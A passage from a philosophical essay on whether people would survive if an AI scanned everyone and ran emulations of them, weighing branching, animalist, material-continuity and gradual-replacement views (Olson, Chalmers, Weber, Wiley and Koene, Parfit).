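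This view is hard to accept because identity is transitive. If BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is Dave, then BioDave is DigiDave, even though one of them may be hungry while the other is not. Brown rejects this conclusion because he thinks that if anything is fundamental to our notion of identity, it is that there is only one of each of us. A defender of branching can answer that Dave's consciousness continues in both beings even though they are two people, but it is then unclear whether "identity" is still the right word. The view also doesn't tell Dave what to expect. If he asks before the scan whether he will next see the laboratory or the simulated world, the answer "both" only describes what will happen to his successors. Gäb thinks this question has a definite answer, although we have no theory that would tell us what it is. Someone who believes that there is nothing more to a person than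 physical and psychological continuity will reply that Dave already has all the facts.

The philosopher David Lewis found a way to allow branching while keeping identity transitive. As Parfit explains it, Lewis held that two persons existed all along and shared their earlier stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Parfit asks whether the present stage of one person already has the important psychological relation to the other's future. It seems that it must, because the two have the same present stage, and then each has that relation to someone else's future. Lewis's account also makes the present population depend on the future, so that if the AI will run a thousand emulations of everyone, eight trillion people are living on Earth today.

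Chalmers thinks an optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission, in which Dave survives as both beings without being identical to either. This avoids the contradiction, but it relies on Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters. It also has the awkward consequence that DigiDave has a claim to half of Dave's house.

### A thousand copies of everyone

Under every possible objective except preserving *Homo sapiens*, the AI has little reason to stop at one emulation per person. An AI that has to keep minds running could use extra copies as backups, and one that maximizes reported satisfaction would get more reports from them. Suppose it destroys the brains and starts a thousand emulations of each person at the same moment.

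Under a no-rival clause, a person survives as an emulation only if nobody else has as good a claim to be that person. An AI that ran one emulation of each person would save humanity, but running a second of each would kill everyone. Ten stored copies of Ana are not yet rivals, but if the AI ran all ten in step as a safeguard against hardware failure, none of them would be Ana on a strict reading of the clause. The clause also gives an AI that wants its emulations to be the original people a reason to destroy the originals' brains, because each living original is a rival.

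Under the closest-continuer theory, the copies tie. Walker notes that Nozick's version gives no way to pick one out of many equal copies, and he compares any choice among them to a lottery in which the replicas draw numbers from a hat and the winner becomes the real Mark Walker. On Brown's version, spatial and temporal connections might break the tie, but then Ana would be whichever emulation started a millisecond early or ran on the nearest server, and it is hard to believe that her life could depend on such a difference.

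On the branching and type views, everyone survives a thousand times over, but the additional copies may do little for the person who entered the scanner. Brown points out that nobody would care whether there were a million emulations of them or a million and one. The emulations themselves would care, though. If the AI deleted 999 Anas on the first morning, each would lose about as much as someone who forgot part of a morning. If it waited thirty years, it would delete 999 people with their own friendships and plans, and very few of them would take comfort in the survival of one token of the Ana type.

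The copies would also inherit Ana's debts and crimes. Walker imagines a man named McCoy who kills his rival and then steps into a replicating machine. If the law adopted a bodily theory, the replica would be a new person, innocent of the killing, and murder would become much easier to get away with. Walker counts this as a reason to reject the bodily theory, though it seems to be a better reason for a law than for a belief about who has survived. A psychological rule also gets complicated if there are a thousand replicas of McCoy, because a court would have to decide whether to imprison them all. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* gives an account of legal and moral responsibility that permits branching and relies on the same distinction between types and tokens.

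An AI that wanted to respect the survival view could avoid most of these problems by running one emulation of each person, but it would still be taking a large risk with healthy people. Defenders of uploading tend to use examples in which the alternative is death or something close to it. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) describes a crash victim with hours to live who must choose between uploading and a dangerous brain transplant. He recommends uploading because it preserves functional and psychological continuity. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, the grandchildren of people alive today wonder why their grandparents rejected brain preservation and uploading as ways to overcome death. Despite his own doubts, Gäb tells his dying patient to go ahead because the patient has nothing to lose. A healthy thirty-year-old might lose fifty years of life if the continuity theory is wrong. Chalmers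 leans toward the optimistic view of destructive uploading but says he would hesitate before undergoing it.

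## The view that everyone would die

Someone can accept that every emulation works, is conscious and behaves like the person it came from, and still conclude that the AI has killed eight billion people. In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, Olson grants for the sake of argument that there could be "computer people", conscious and intelligent beings that exist because a program is running, but he denies that any of us could become one. He points out that, similarly, there might be gods even if none of us could become one.

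### The thinking-animal argument

Most theories of personal identity begin by asking what it takes for a person to last from one time to another. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, thinks we should first ask what we are, and his answer is that each of us is numerically identical with a human animal. He is talking about the people who now walk the earth, and he leaves open whether there could be people who aren't animals. By his own estimate, about nine in ten philosophers who write on the subject reject animalism or say things that conflict with it. His argument for it asks you to consider what is sitting in your chair:

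1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the only thinking being sitting in your chair.
4. Therefore, you are that animal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent has to give one of them up.

Denying premise 1 means denying that there are any human animals, and presumably any organisms at all. A few philosophical views imply this. On one of them, nothing can change its parts, so what looks like a single organism taking in food and shedding cells is a rapid succession of different objects. But denying premise 1 gives most opponents of animalism little help, because many of them think that a person is made of the same matter as an animal, or is a series of stages in an animal's life. There could be no such persons if there were no animals.

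Denying premise 2 also has implausible consequences. The animal in your chair has a healthy human brain and a long education, so if it can't think, it is hard to see how any animal could, and dogs would be no more sentient than trees. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker accepts that animals can't think. He argues that mental states have characteristic causes and effects, and that only something that persists by psychological continuity can have states with those causes and effects. Animals don't persist that way, since each of them was once an embryo with no psychology. Shoemaker concludes that animals cannot think, although persons made of the same matter can. This explains why the animal can't think, but it is strange that a brain should produce thoughts for something else and none for the animal whose head it is in.

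That leaves premise 3. If the animal thinks and you are not the animal, there are two thinkers in the chair. Opponents reply that we count the two as one for everyday purposes because they overlap completely, so Olson's wife, to use his example, is not a bigamist. The harder problem is how you could know which of the two you are. You may be sure that you are the person, but the animal has the same brain and the same reasons, and it wrongly draws the same conclusion about itself. One proposed solution is that the word "I" refers only to persons, so when the animal says "I am a person", it makes a true statement about you. But then the animal has all of our reason and self-awareness without being a person, which makes it unclear why being a person should matter. Brueckner and Buford argue in *Thinking Animals and Epistemology* that the argument depends on an implausible premise about knowledge,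 but even if they are right, there would still be two thinkers in the chair.

A more damaging objection, from Zimmerman, is that the argument's premises keep at least some plausibility when "human animal" is replaced with other terms, such as "mere body". If your body and the animal are different things, you cannot be both, so the argument can't show by itself that you are the animal. But this offers little help to someone who hopes to survive the scan, because the body is as material as the animal and would stay in the scanner too.

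### Why no procedure can upload an animal

In *To be human is to be animal*, Olson compares uploading an animal to sending bricks to Australia by scanning them and asking someone at the building site to download them. The scan might leave the animal unharmed, kill it or scatter its atoms, but in each case the animal would not turn into information and travel to the computer. Nobody could truthfully say of a server that it was once a microscopic embryo.

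Olson thinks a person would not survive gradual replacement either, though it looks more promising because animals exchange their matter all the time. A bullet lodged in a man's shoulder is inside the animal but not part of it, because growth, metabolism and repair go on around the bullet and never in it. He thinks the same is true of a steel hip or an electronic brain implant. If surgeons replaced a person's organs one by one with artificial devices, the animal would shrink as more equipment was attached to it, until it could no longer maintain its living functions and died. The equipment might then have a mental life like the dead person's, with memories of that person's life.

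An AI that used nanotransfer would replace only the brain. On this view, Ana's body might stay alive for a while, supported by devices that were not part of it, but whoever was thinking would not be Ana. Reconstructing people from their letters and videos would not bring them back either, because those people were animals that died long ago.

Animalism also implies that a human animal on life support with no possibility of consciousness is still one of us, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Animalism and Personal Identity* (2021) notes. Its defenders may not welcome the consequence that an AI could put all eight billion people into permanent comas without anyone dying. Even if animalism is right about who has died, whether survival is worth having is a separate question.

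### Matter, gaps and jumps

The case against survival rests on a principle about all material things, so it doesn't need animalism. According to Olson, a material thing can replace all of its matter over time, as human bodies largely do, but not all at once. Some of the old matter must always be present alongside the new. A scan transfers no matter from the brain to the computer, so if we are material things of any kind, none of us could move into the computer this way.

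To show what goes wrong without this principle, he imagines two societies devoted to Wittgenstein, each with a scan of his brain made shortly before his death. The British society wants a replica that can answer questions about his work, because it thinks the man himself has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants the original back to attract foreign visitors. Each society runs its scan on a computer, and there seems to be nothing the Austrians could do differently. So if uploading moved people, bringing Wittgenstein back would be no different from creating somebody exactly like him.

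Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argue, as Olson reports it, that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence and that material things cannot have such gaps. Schneider gives a popular version of this argument in an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* that Nautilus published. She uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumor, pays a company to transfer him into an android. But like the traveler in Parfit's second story, he is still in the scanner afterwards. If we plot a person's position against time, an ordinary life makes an unbroken line. The man who leaves the laboratory and flies to a colony on the moon continues Jake's line. For the android to be Jake, he would have to get from the scanner to the android without crossing the space between them, and change from living tissue to an artificial body at the same moment. Schneider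 calls the android an "unwitting impostor". Killing the man in the scanner would not make the android Jake, because the android's line would still begin somewhere else.

One could answer that some things do jump. A company can move its registered office from Oslo to Lima when someone signs a document, without passing through the countries in between. Olson himself says he cannot understand why Corabi and Schneider think gaps are impossible. He suspects that if they are, it is because a material thing has to cause its own continued existence. Food and doctors may help, but they can't be the whole cause. In a destructive scan, the equipment would be nearly the whole cause, and the brain would contribute only a record of how it was arranged. This seems a better objection than the one about gaps, and the company example doesn't affect it, because a company is not made of matter in the way a person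 seems to be.

A defender of uploading could reply that people are more like companies than bricks, but then we need to know what kind of thing a person is. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, examines several possibilities for an uploaded person, including an immaterial soul, a computer or part of one, and a pattern. The computer is a poor candidate. Olson argues that if programming could make the machine itself conscious, uploading someone would produce two conscious beings, the uploaded person and the machine, so the survival view can also lead to two thinkers in one place. Both would seem to remember the same life, and neither could tell whether the memories were its own.

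Another view is that an animal constitutes a person the way a lump of clay constitutes a statue. A statue can get a new arm and then consist of a different lump, and perhaps a person could likewise come to consist of part of a computer. But the statue keeps most of its old clay, so the comparison doesn't explain how anything made of matter could survive losing all of it at once.

### Faxing a person

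Goldwater bases his claim that only abstract minds could be uploaded on the nature of transmission. As a child he wondered how his father's fax machine could send a piece of paper down a telephone line, and why the paper was still there afterwards. The answer is that the paper doesn't go anywhere. One machine reads the marks and sends instructions, and the other prints a second sheet. He thinks that uploading works in the same way, which gives the following argument:

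1. To upload a mind is to transmit it as information to a separate receiver.
2. Transmitting information creates another instance of it at the receiver.
3. So a mind can be uploaded only if it can have several instances at once.
4. Only abstract objects can have several instances at once. A concrete thing can only have duplicates.
5. Therefore, a mind can be uploaded only if it is an abstract object.

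Goldwater uses books and paintings to show the difference. A book can outlast its manuscript, as *Hamlet* has, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the photographs are. The leading theories of identity treat people like paintings. This is obvious for animalism, but Goldwater says it is also true of Locke's memory theory, on which at most one of two people with the same memories can be their real owner. In the stories that make the memory theory attractive, the memories usually travel with an object, such as the prince's soul or a transplanted brain, as the words of a mailed letter travel with the paper. Uploading is more like faxing the letter, because only the information is sent.

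The argument that the scan kills everyone succeeds only if minds are concrete, and Goldwater takes no position on whether they are. Olson gives a reason to think that a person could not be a pattern, which is that people change, for instance when they fall asleep, and patterns don't. When we rearrange a circle of chairs into a square, the circular pattern does not become square. Goldwater answers that an author can revise a novel and not just one copy of it. He also suggests that an abstract person might think only in the sense that some physical instance does the thinking. That suggestion could work against him, since a person who fears the scanner may well care most about the instance that is thinking now.

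A continuity theorist would probably reject the inference to step 3. Even if Ana is a concrete thing that can be in only one place, she might survive when a computer uses information about her brain to rebuild her. When engineers move a running program from one server to another, they would ordinarily say that the same run has continued. Goldwater could reply that one run ended and a duplicate began. The comparison with a fax machine doesn't settle this dispute, because people might be able to survive changes that a sheet of paper can't. But that claim needs an argument, and Goldwater is right that calling the procedure a "transfer" doesn't provide one.

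### The brain-transplant test

Suppose that surgeons destroyed the brain in somebody else's head and put yours in its place. The person who woke up would have your memories and plans. Olson admits that it is easy to get most people, or at least most Western-educated philosophy students, to agree that this person would be you with a new body.

This is a serious problem for animalism, because the surgeons have not moved an animal. They have moved an organ from one animal to another, as they would in a liver transplant. The animal that was in your chair stays behind without its brain. If the surgeons moved only the cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, that animal might even still be alive. If you went with your brain, you have been separated from the animal, and since nothing can be separated from itself, you were never the animal. Olson says this is the argument that persuades most philosophers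 to reject animalism.

His main reply is that the story misleads us. Outside science fiction, anyone who has your memories and character is you, so we treat psychological continuity as conclusive evidence of identity. We also care more about a person's mind than about which animal is which. These habits never cause mistakes in real life, but they could in a case nobody has met.

Olson adds that the rule already has exceptions. If each half of your cerebrum went into a different head, both recipients would be psychologically continuous with you, but they couldn't both be you. And when we think about actual people, we seem to judge identity by the animal. Most of us believe that we were once fetuses, although no adult has any psychological connection with a 12-week-old fetus. The family of a man in a persistent vegetative state may think that his life has lost its value, but they don't usually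 think that the organism in the bed is something other than him. He asks which is harder to believe: that no animal can think, that there are two thinkers wherever there seems to be one, or that you would stay behind if your cerebrum were transplanted.

These replies show how the intuition could be wrong, but they do little to weaken it. The divided cerebrum is an exception because one thing cannot be two things, and that reason doesn't apply when there is only one recipient. The transplant case remains good evidence against animalism.

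The intuition that you would go with your brain in a transplant counts against animalism, but it is much weaker evidence that you would survive a scan. A transplant moves living brain tissue, and the intuition can be explained by saying that each of us is that tissue. Olson reports that a few philosophers, including Parfit in his later work, say that we are brains or parts of brains, and Olson (2015) discusses Parfit's claim that we are not human beings. Such brain-based views reject animalism because they hold that you go where your brain goes. But they also imply that a destructive scan kills you, because it cuts your brain into slices. In Nautilus, Schneider describes a related position called brain-based materialism, which holds that thinking depends on the brain and cannot move to another material.

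In the usual transplant story, the brain and the memories move together, so we can't use it to determine which of them the person goes with. Shoemaker imagined a machine that separates them by reading and erasing the contents of one brain and writing them into a blank brain in another body. He held that the person moves to the new body, and Olson doesn't know whether any other philosopher has agreed. That probably understates Shoemaker's support, since Walker and anyone who accepts the Wide version of Parfit's criterion ought to agree. Still, his claim is much more controversial than the claim that a person goes with a transplanted brain, which suggests that the brain tissue matters to many people.

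A brain-based view has odd implications of its own. If you are your brain, you weigh about three pounds and have never seen yourself in a mirror. The problem of too many thinkers also returns, because an animal with a thinking brain would seem to be thinking too. The choice between the two views would matter if the AI kept eight billion living brains in tanks and disposed of the bodies. On a brain-based view everyone would survive, but on an animalist view everyone would die, because a brain in a tank isn't an organism.

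### The charge of prejudice in favor of carbon

Olson's argument against uploading allows that Ana's emulation is conscious, and he sees nothing in the idea of a person that rules out inorganic people. His argument concerns only whether the emulation is the same person as the woman who was scanned. He can therefore deny that the emulation is Ana, even if it thinks, feels and remembers as she did, without being prejudiced against minds that run on silicon.

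The principle of material continuity applies whether the new body is made of silicon or flesh. It implies that the man who steps out of a teletransporter on Mars is a new person, even though he is flesh and blood. The principle should also work in the other direction. If computer people are material things, an AI that scanned one, switched her off and grew a human body with her memories would have killed her, even though the new body was made of carbon.

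The charge is stronger against Olson's claims about replacing parts. On his view, an artificial neuron that did everything the old one did would still not be part of the animal, because it isn't living tissue and the animal's blood doesn't nourish it. He can say that this follows from what an organism is and implies nothing about the value of machines. But someone who cares about what the neuron does could agree with him about organisms and, for that reason, doubt that we are organisms.

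### Eight billion deaths

Someone who follows Parfit could accept that everyone has died and deny that this matters. Olson tests that response with a story in which kidnappers scan you without harming you, then make you choose whether they torture the human being with your body or the emulation. If uploading preserved what matters in survival, you should be indifferent. Olson would choose to have the emulation tortured even if he were completely selfish, and he suspects that a selfish person wouldn't care about the emulation at all.

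The test is not decisive, because people may choose as they do simply because they believe the emulation is someone else. It also uses a non-destructive scan, and people might feel differently if no human being were left afterwards. Olson replies that what matters to you cannot depend on whether somebody else exists, and Parfit assumes the same. But Olson says he isn't very confident about the test, and *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (Olson 2022) returns to whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it couldn't move us to a computer.

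If the pessimists are right about identity, the AI's announcement is false. Everyone who was alive before the scan is dead, and eight billion new people have taken their places. The new people seem to remember childhoods and weddings that they never experienced. When Ana's emulation calls her mother's emulation to check that she is safe, both are relieved, although they have never met. There are no funerals, because everyone who might have mourned is dead and the new people think that nobody is missing. Gäb says that a pessimist would call each of them a "self-deluded impostor", which is unkind because they have deceived nobody and had no say in the matter. The new people might be happy, and their lives might be worth a great deal, but everyone who was alive before the scan would still have died.

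An emulation of an animalist would remember writing papers against uploading, but if those papers were correct, someone else wrote them. He could reread them and conclude that, since he is not an animal, he has existed only since the upload.

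## The view that only gradual replacement preserves the person

One compromise is that a scan kills people but a slow enough replacement of their neurons doesn't. On this view, an AI that replaced everyone's neurons over several years would save eight billion people, while an AI that sliced and scanned their brains would kill them, even if both produced exactly the same machines. Weber (2025) defends this position, which he calls selective optimism, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. Chalmers is also drawn to it, as he is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement but unsure whether they would survive a destructive scan.

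### One percent a month

In Chalmers's main example, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. They replace another 1 percent a month later, and after 100 months, a little over eight years, nothing of the original brain is left. Chalmers assumes that Dave remains conscious in the same way throughout, and we can leave aside for now whether his experience would fade. If Dave₀ is Dave before the surgery and Daveₙ is the system after *n* months, the argument runs as follows:

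1. For every *n* below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ.
2. If, for every *n* below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ, then Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.
3. Therefore, Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.

The argument depends on premise 1, which says that no single step ends Dave's life. Premise 2 only applies the transitivity of identity a hundred times. Chalmers finds it hard to see how changing 1 percent of a system could change which system it is. If an opponent says that Dave died in a particular month, Chalmers can divide that month's surgery into smaller and smaller operations until the opponent has to say that replacing one neuron killed Dave. But neurons die in everyone's brain, so we would then have to worry that their deaths had been killing us without our noticing.

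Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, accepts that he would survive the first operation, but denies that we can infer anything from this about the ninetieth. He thinks he could survive having 1 percent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive fairly common head injuries, but he obviously couldn't survive having all of it replaced by Lego. One could object that silicon circuits, unlike Lego bricks, could keep the brain functioning. Weir replies that this helps only if preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove.

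Weir is right that everyday neural death can't support the later steps, because losing one neuron from a living brain is quite unlike losing the last living neuron from a silicon one. But the difference between silicon and Lego is still some evidence for Chalmers. Unlike Dave, somebody who slowly acquired a Lego brain would start to forget words and fall over, and their family could see roughly when things went wrong.

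### A heap of neurons

Chalmers acknowledges that his argument has the form of a sorites paradox. A heap of sand always seems to remain a heap when we remove one grain. If we apply this 9,999 times to a heap of 10,000 grains, we conclude that a single grain is a heap. Each step looks harmless but the conclusion is false, so we can't prove that a hundred months of surgery are harmless by showing that each month's surgery is.

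The paradox doesn't show that Dave dies either. We already know that a heap of sand differs from a single grain, but whether Dave and Dave₁₀₀ are different people is the question at issue. Wiley and Koene (2016) make this point in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* to defend a related argument of their own. It is a good answer to anyone who cites the paradox as a refutation, but it doesn't make the reasoning reliable.

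Someone who thinks Dave is gone by the end can say that replacing one particular neuron killed him, that for some months there is no fact about whether he is alive, or that his survival is a matter of degree. Chalmers finds all of these hard to accept. He also doubts there is any reason to think the surgery gradually kills Dave, since our brains replace their matter over the years anyway and the same reasoning might show that we are all gradually dying. An animalist could answer that ordinary replacement exchanges living matter for living matter.

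Indeterminate survival is harder to believe in than an indeterminate heap. If Dave asks whether he will be alive in month 60, he expects the answer to be yes or no. Weber suggests a psychological explanation: we usually imagine our own futures from the inside, and we can't imagine a borderline case of having an experience. But a case we can't imagine may still be possible.

A selective optimist most needs a reason to treat gradual replacement and the scan differently, and none of this provides one.

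### What a scan leaves out

Weber thinks the relevant difference is in immanent causation, in which the causes of a thing's later states lie within the thing itself. For example, a rock is round today mostly because it was round yesterday. Philosophers contrast this with transeunt causation, in which one thing affects another. Suppose, to adapt one of Weber's examples, that a statue by Michelangelo has crumbled to dust and restorers put every grain back in its place. Weber says they have made a replica, because although it has all the original matter, the earlier statue didn't cause its present shape in the right way.

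Weber uses the same idea to explain why the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. A car that comes back from the garage with new brakes is still your car. But if the mechanics threw away every part overnight and assembled the same model from new ones, you would have a new car. On his account, the level of immanent causation depends on how far an object's old parts, rather than newly added ones, cause its next state. Once new parts have been in use for a while, the object incorporates them and they count as old.

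He illustrates this with an object that has 100 identical parts, each with an equal share in causing what the object does next. A new part becomes old after three units of time. If someone replaces one part per unit, after ten units there are ten replacements, seven of which have become old. With three parts still new, the level of immanent causation is 97 percent. It falls to 85 percent at five parts per unit and 70 percent at ten. At 34 parts per unit, the last original part would be replaced before any replacement had become old, and the level would reach zero, as it does when everything is replaced at once.

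Applied to brains, Weber's argument in condensed form is:

1. Gradual replacement involves a high level of immanent causation, and a destructive scan involves a low one.
2. Because of this difference, the same mental hardware lasts through gradual replacement but not through a scan.
3. A person survives only if their mental hardware lasts and keeps working.
4. Therefore, a person can survive gradual replacement but not a scan.

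Weber uses the term "mental hardware" to avoid arguing over whether a silicon object can be a brain. In gradual replacement, he thinks, a single object slowly turns from an organic brain into an artificial one, because its remaining neurons and the incorporated devices keep producing its next state. In a scan, somebody builds a second object from a record of the old brain. This distinction fits the Narrow version of Parfit's criterion, which Weber considers arguably the standard view of personal identity. He supports that criterion by imagining that surgeons destroy all of your body except your brain, which they keep working normally. Your mental life would continue, and it is hard to deny that you would too.

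Weber adds that even animalists can distinguish between the two procedures, because replacing neurons doesn't have to kill the rest of the organism, while a destructive scan presumably destroys all of it. This would not comfort many people, because on Olson's version of animalism, the surviving organism would no longer be doing the thinking.

The condensed argument also has a gap. Premise 3 states a necessary condition for survival, so it can support the claim that the scan kills people. To show that gradual replacement can save them, Weber must also claim that lasting, working hardware is sufficient for survival.

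He says he would choose the gradual procedure for himself and that this preference isn't irrational, but he doesn't claim to have settled the matter. In *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism*, Weber (2025) defends optimism about uploading more generally, arguing that one person could plausibly become several. He is therefore not committed to the view that every scan is fatal.

### Speeding up the surgery

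Weber developed his account partly to answer Wiley and Koene, who argue that gradual replacement and destructive scanning must have the same result for the person. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that the scan data are used to build a physical artificial brain, atom-for-atom identical to the one gradual replacement would have produced.

"Uploading All of Humanity: Survival, Replacement or Death" connects the two procedures through a third, in which all of the artificial neurons take over at once when someone flips a switch. Gradual replacement turns into this procedure if we keep shortening the interval between operations. It is already fairly fast, since a 100-day procedure would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second, and a one-day procedure about a million. We can also enlarge the part replaced in each operation, from 1 percent of the brain to 10 percent, then a hemisphere,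 then the whole brain.

If Dave survives slow replacement but dies in fast replacement, either there is a sharp cutoff, so that he lives at one speed and dies at a speed only slightly greater, or there is a blend, in which the finished brain might be 70 percent Dave and 30 percent someone new. Wiley and Koene find the blend especially baffling, because the surgeons would have to bring a fraction of a new person into existence. They conclude that the speed of replacement makes no difference to whether Dave survives.

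Wiley and Koene also compare the switch with a scan. If both happen all at once, the main remaining difference is distance, because the scanned person's new brain might be across the room. But an artificial neuron can't occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces. They put the two neurons' centers roughly 10 to 100 microns apart, so even replacement inside the skull moves each neuron's function a little. Anyone who thinks that a few microns are safe and a few meters are fatal must again choose between a sharp cutoff and a gradual change from safe to fatal. Wiley and Koene suspect that we prefer microns only because of our size, and ask whether much larger or smaller aliens would draw the line elsewhere.

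They also add up the distances for all 86 billion neurons, which gives a total of 860 to 8,600 kilometers, and argue that a few meters across an operating room is trivial by comparison. This is not a good argument. If 80,000 people in a stadium each moved half a meter to the next seat, they would move 40 kilometers in total, but they would all still be in the stadium.

Wiley and Koene conclude that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does, and they think both do. Chalmers argues similarly, shortening the replacement from years to hours, minutes and seconds, and finally replacing the whole brain at once, though he is less sure of the last step. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate systems, part brain and part silicon, are vital to preserving identity. Goldwater resists the last step on different grounds, arguing that replacing parts isn't a kind of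 uploading at all, just as replacing a page bit by bit isn't faxing it. Weber regards this as a dispute about words.

Weber answers that the reasoning about speed proves too much, because it would also apply to cars. Twenty years of repairs and one night of rebuilding could produce identical cars, yet hardly anyone thinks that the original survives the night. If we believe that cars and trees survive slow but not sudden replacement, we have already accepted either sharp cutoffs or borderline cases. Weber suggests that people may survive completely above some threshold of immanent causation, with borderline cases only below it. The location of the threshold would itself be vague.

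Wiley and Koene might appeal to simplicity. No measurement of the finished brain could show how quickly the surgeons had built it, so they see no reason to believe in an undetectable property that depends on the surgeons' speed. But an object's history can matter without leaving a trace. A perfect forgery is still a forgery because of who painted it, even if no laboratory can distinguish it from the original. The equivalence argument relies on treating identical results as strong evidence of identical survival, and someone who thinks causes matter will reject that.

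Weber's comparison with cars also has a weakness. We could settle whether the rebuilt car is the same car by agreeing on how to use the words, but Chalmers notes that personal survival seems to depend on more than that. On Weber's view, if an AI sped up the surgery slightly, people who would definitely have survived might become borderline cases, though nobody would feel or remember anything different. This implication is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that speed is irrelevant.

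### Whether the new parts belong to the old brain

Corabi and Schneider think gradual replacement fails to preserve the person for the same reasons as a sudden scan. One of their objections, as Goldwater reports it, is that however long the procedure takes, there must be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the copy comes into being. Chalmers replied that they had misunderstood the procedure, because the artificial neurons start working one at a time and there is never a completed copy waiting to be switched on.

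Schneider's objection about jumps might also apply to gradual replacement. If the few microns that Wiley and Koene describe between a neuron and its replacement count as a small jump, gradual replacement involves 86 billion of them. But Weber can reply that replacing a part doesn't move the person, just as replacing a plank doesn't move a ship.

Corabi and Schneider do better against Chalmers's appeal to the stream of consciousness. Chalmers argues that if Dave's brain stays active, replacing a neuron won't interrupt his consciousness from one moment to the next, so his consciousness will be continuous throughout. It will therefore be a single stream, and Dave will survive. Their reply, which Weir summarizes, depends on what "continuous" means. If it means whatever is enough to preserve the same person, then showing that silicon circuits support consciousness doesn't show that Dave's consciousness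 is continuous. If it means something weaker, Dave's survival doesn't follow. Every moment of the hundred months could contain experience, with the early experiences belonging to Dave and the later ones to an artificial mind that had replaced him. His family might notice no change, but Corabi and Schneider point out that they wouldn't notice an indistinguishable replica either.

Weber's account of incorporation has a similar problem. If a brain incorporates a silicon neuron just by using it for a while, the surgeons may be building a new machine inside Dave's skull as his brain disappears. If incorporation means that the neuron becomes part of the same brain, then its working doesn't show that the brain has incorporated it. When wood petrifies, minerals gradually replace it and can preserve its structure down to the cells, but nobody would say that the tree has survived as a stone.

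Weber could answer that the stone doesn't do what the tree did, while the silicon brain does what Dave's brain did. This difference is real, but an artificial brain built from a scan would also do what Dave's brain did. Weber therefore needs lasting hardware and working functions together to be enough for survival, and his everyday examples don't establish this. The repaired car gets car parts, and the tree grows new leaves. We have no familiar case in which a living thing turns into a machine one part at a time and everyone agrees that it still exists.

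This makes the pessimistic reply stronger against Weber than the equivalence argument is. Wiley and Koene's argument leaves him having to accept a vague boundary, as does anyone who believes that a car can survive repairs but not a complete overnight rebuild. The objection to incorporation leaves him without a good reason to think that gradual replacement saves anyone. It doesn't prove that Dave dies, and someone who already thinks that a person goes wherever their working mental hardware goes can reasonably remain unpersuaded.

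### What the AI would have to do

An AI that accepted selective optimism would have to choose a replacement speed based on how long a new neuron takes to count as old. If it takes a day, a steady 100-day procedure would leave about 1 percent of the brain new at any time, but a one-day procedure would finish before any replacement counted as old. If it takes a second, only about one part in 86,000 of the brain would be new at any time during the one-day procedure. Weber gives no figure for brains, and an experiment that could provide one is hard to imagine.

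Going slowly leaves people vulnerable while they wait. At the invented accident rate used earlier, about 8,000 people would die each year, so about 67,000 people whom an immediate scan might have saved would die during a hundred-month procedure. But if the scan kills everyone, eight billion die. Suppose that the AI can carry out both procedures equally well and thinks there is a one in 100,000 chance that only gradual replacement preserves people. The expected loss from scanning is then 80,000 lives, so even this small chance makes the slow procedure the better choice.

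Each new part must also be small compared with what remains of the old brain. Replacing one neuron at a time would be safest, and Dave's 1 percent is probably small enough if each circuit has a month to settle in. Replacing a whole hemisphere in one operation would leave the old parts doing only about half of the causal work, and it is unclear on Weber's account whether half is enough.

Whether the person must stay awake depends on which argument the AI relies on. The best version of Chalmers's argument requires consciousness throughout, but Weber's requires only that the brain keep working, as it does in sleep. In *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, Wiley doubts that an unbroken stream matters at all, partly because people still treat a patient as the same person after medical events that should have broken it, such as ordinary anesthesia.

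Stopping the brain completely would be more dangerous. If the AI froze Ana's brain, replaced its neurons over a hundred months, and then switched it on, none of the artificial neurons would have done anything before that moment. On Weber's account, they would all still be new, and the procedure would be as fatal as replacing everything at once. People whose brains are already in frozen storage would have to be revived before the AI could start replacing their neurons.

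If each of Ana's artificial neurons passed its work to an outside computer after the surgery, as Chalmers allows, she might end up as an emulation running on a server. Copying her file to a new server would then create someone new, just as scanning her brain would have, so the AI would have to replace the old server piece by piece while she was running. If the server burned down, a copy restored from a backup would also be someone new. The AI might be able to spread her hardware slowly across several cities, so that no single fire could destroy most of it. Otherwise she would depend on one machine, as she once depended on one body, and the AI would lose much of its reason for uploading her.

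## The view that humanity would be replaced

Someone can accept that the scan kills all eight billion people and still be undecided about how bad that is. Within about 120 years, nearly everyone now alive will be dead and other people will have taken their places, and we don't call that a catastrophe. The AI replaces everyone in a day, and the replacements have their predecessors' memories. How bad this is depends on whether the dead lost what they had reason to want from survival, and on what else ended with them.

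### Two halves of one brain

Parfit's best-known argument that identity is not what matters in survival uses a story about surgery he adapted from the philosopher David Wiggins. Suppose Ana's body is failing but her brain is healthy. Surgeons divide her brain and put each half into a new body. Two women, Bea and Cleo, wake up, and each has Ana's character and seems to remember her life. The story has some basis in fact, since people have survived strokes and injuries that destroyed half of the brain.

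Ana can't be Bea and not Cleo, because she is related to both in the same way. She can't be both of them either, if Bea and Cleo are two different people. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, remarks that the case seems to involve three people, the original and the two who result. That suggests Ana has not survived. But if the transplant to Cleo had failed, most people who think that a person goes with a transplanted brain would say that Ana had survived as Bea. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. His argument can be put as follows:

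1. If only the transplant to Bea succeeds, Ana's relation to Bea contains everything that matters in survival.
2. The success of the other transplant takes nothing away from Ana's relation to Bea.
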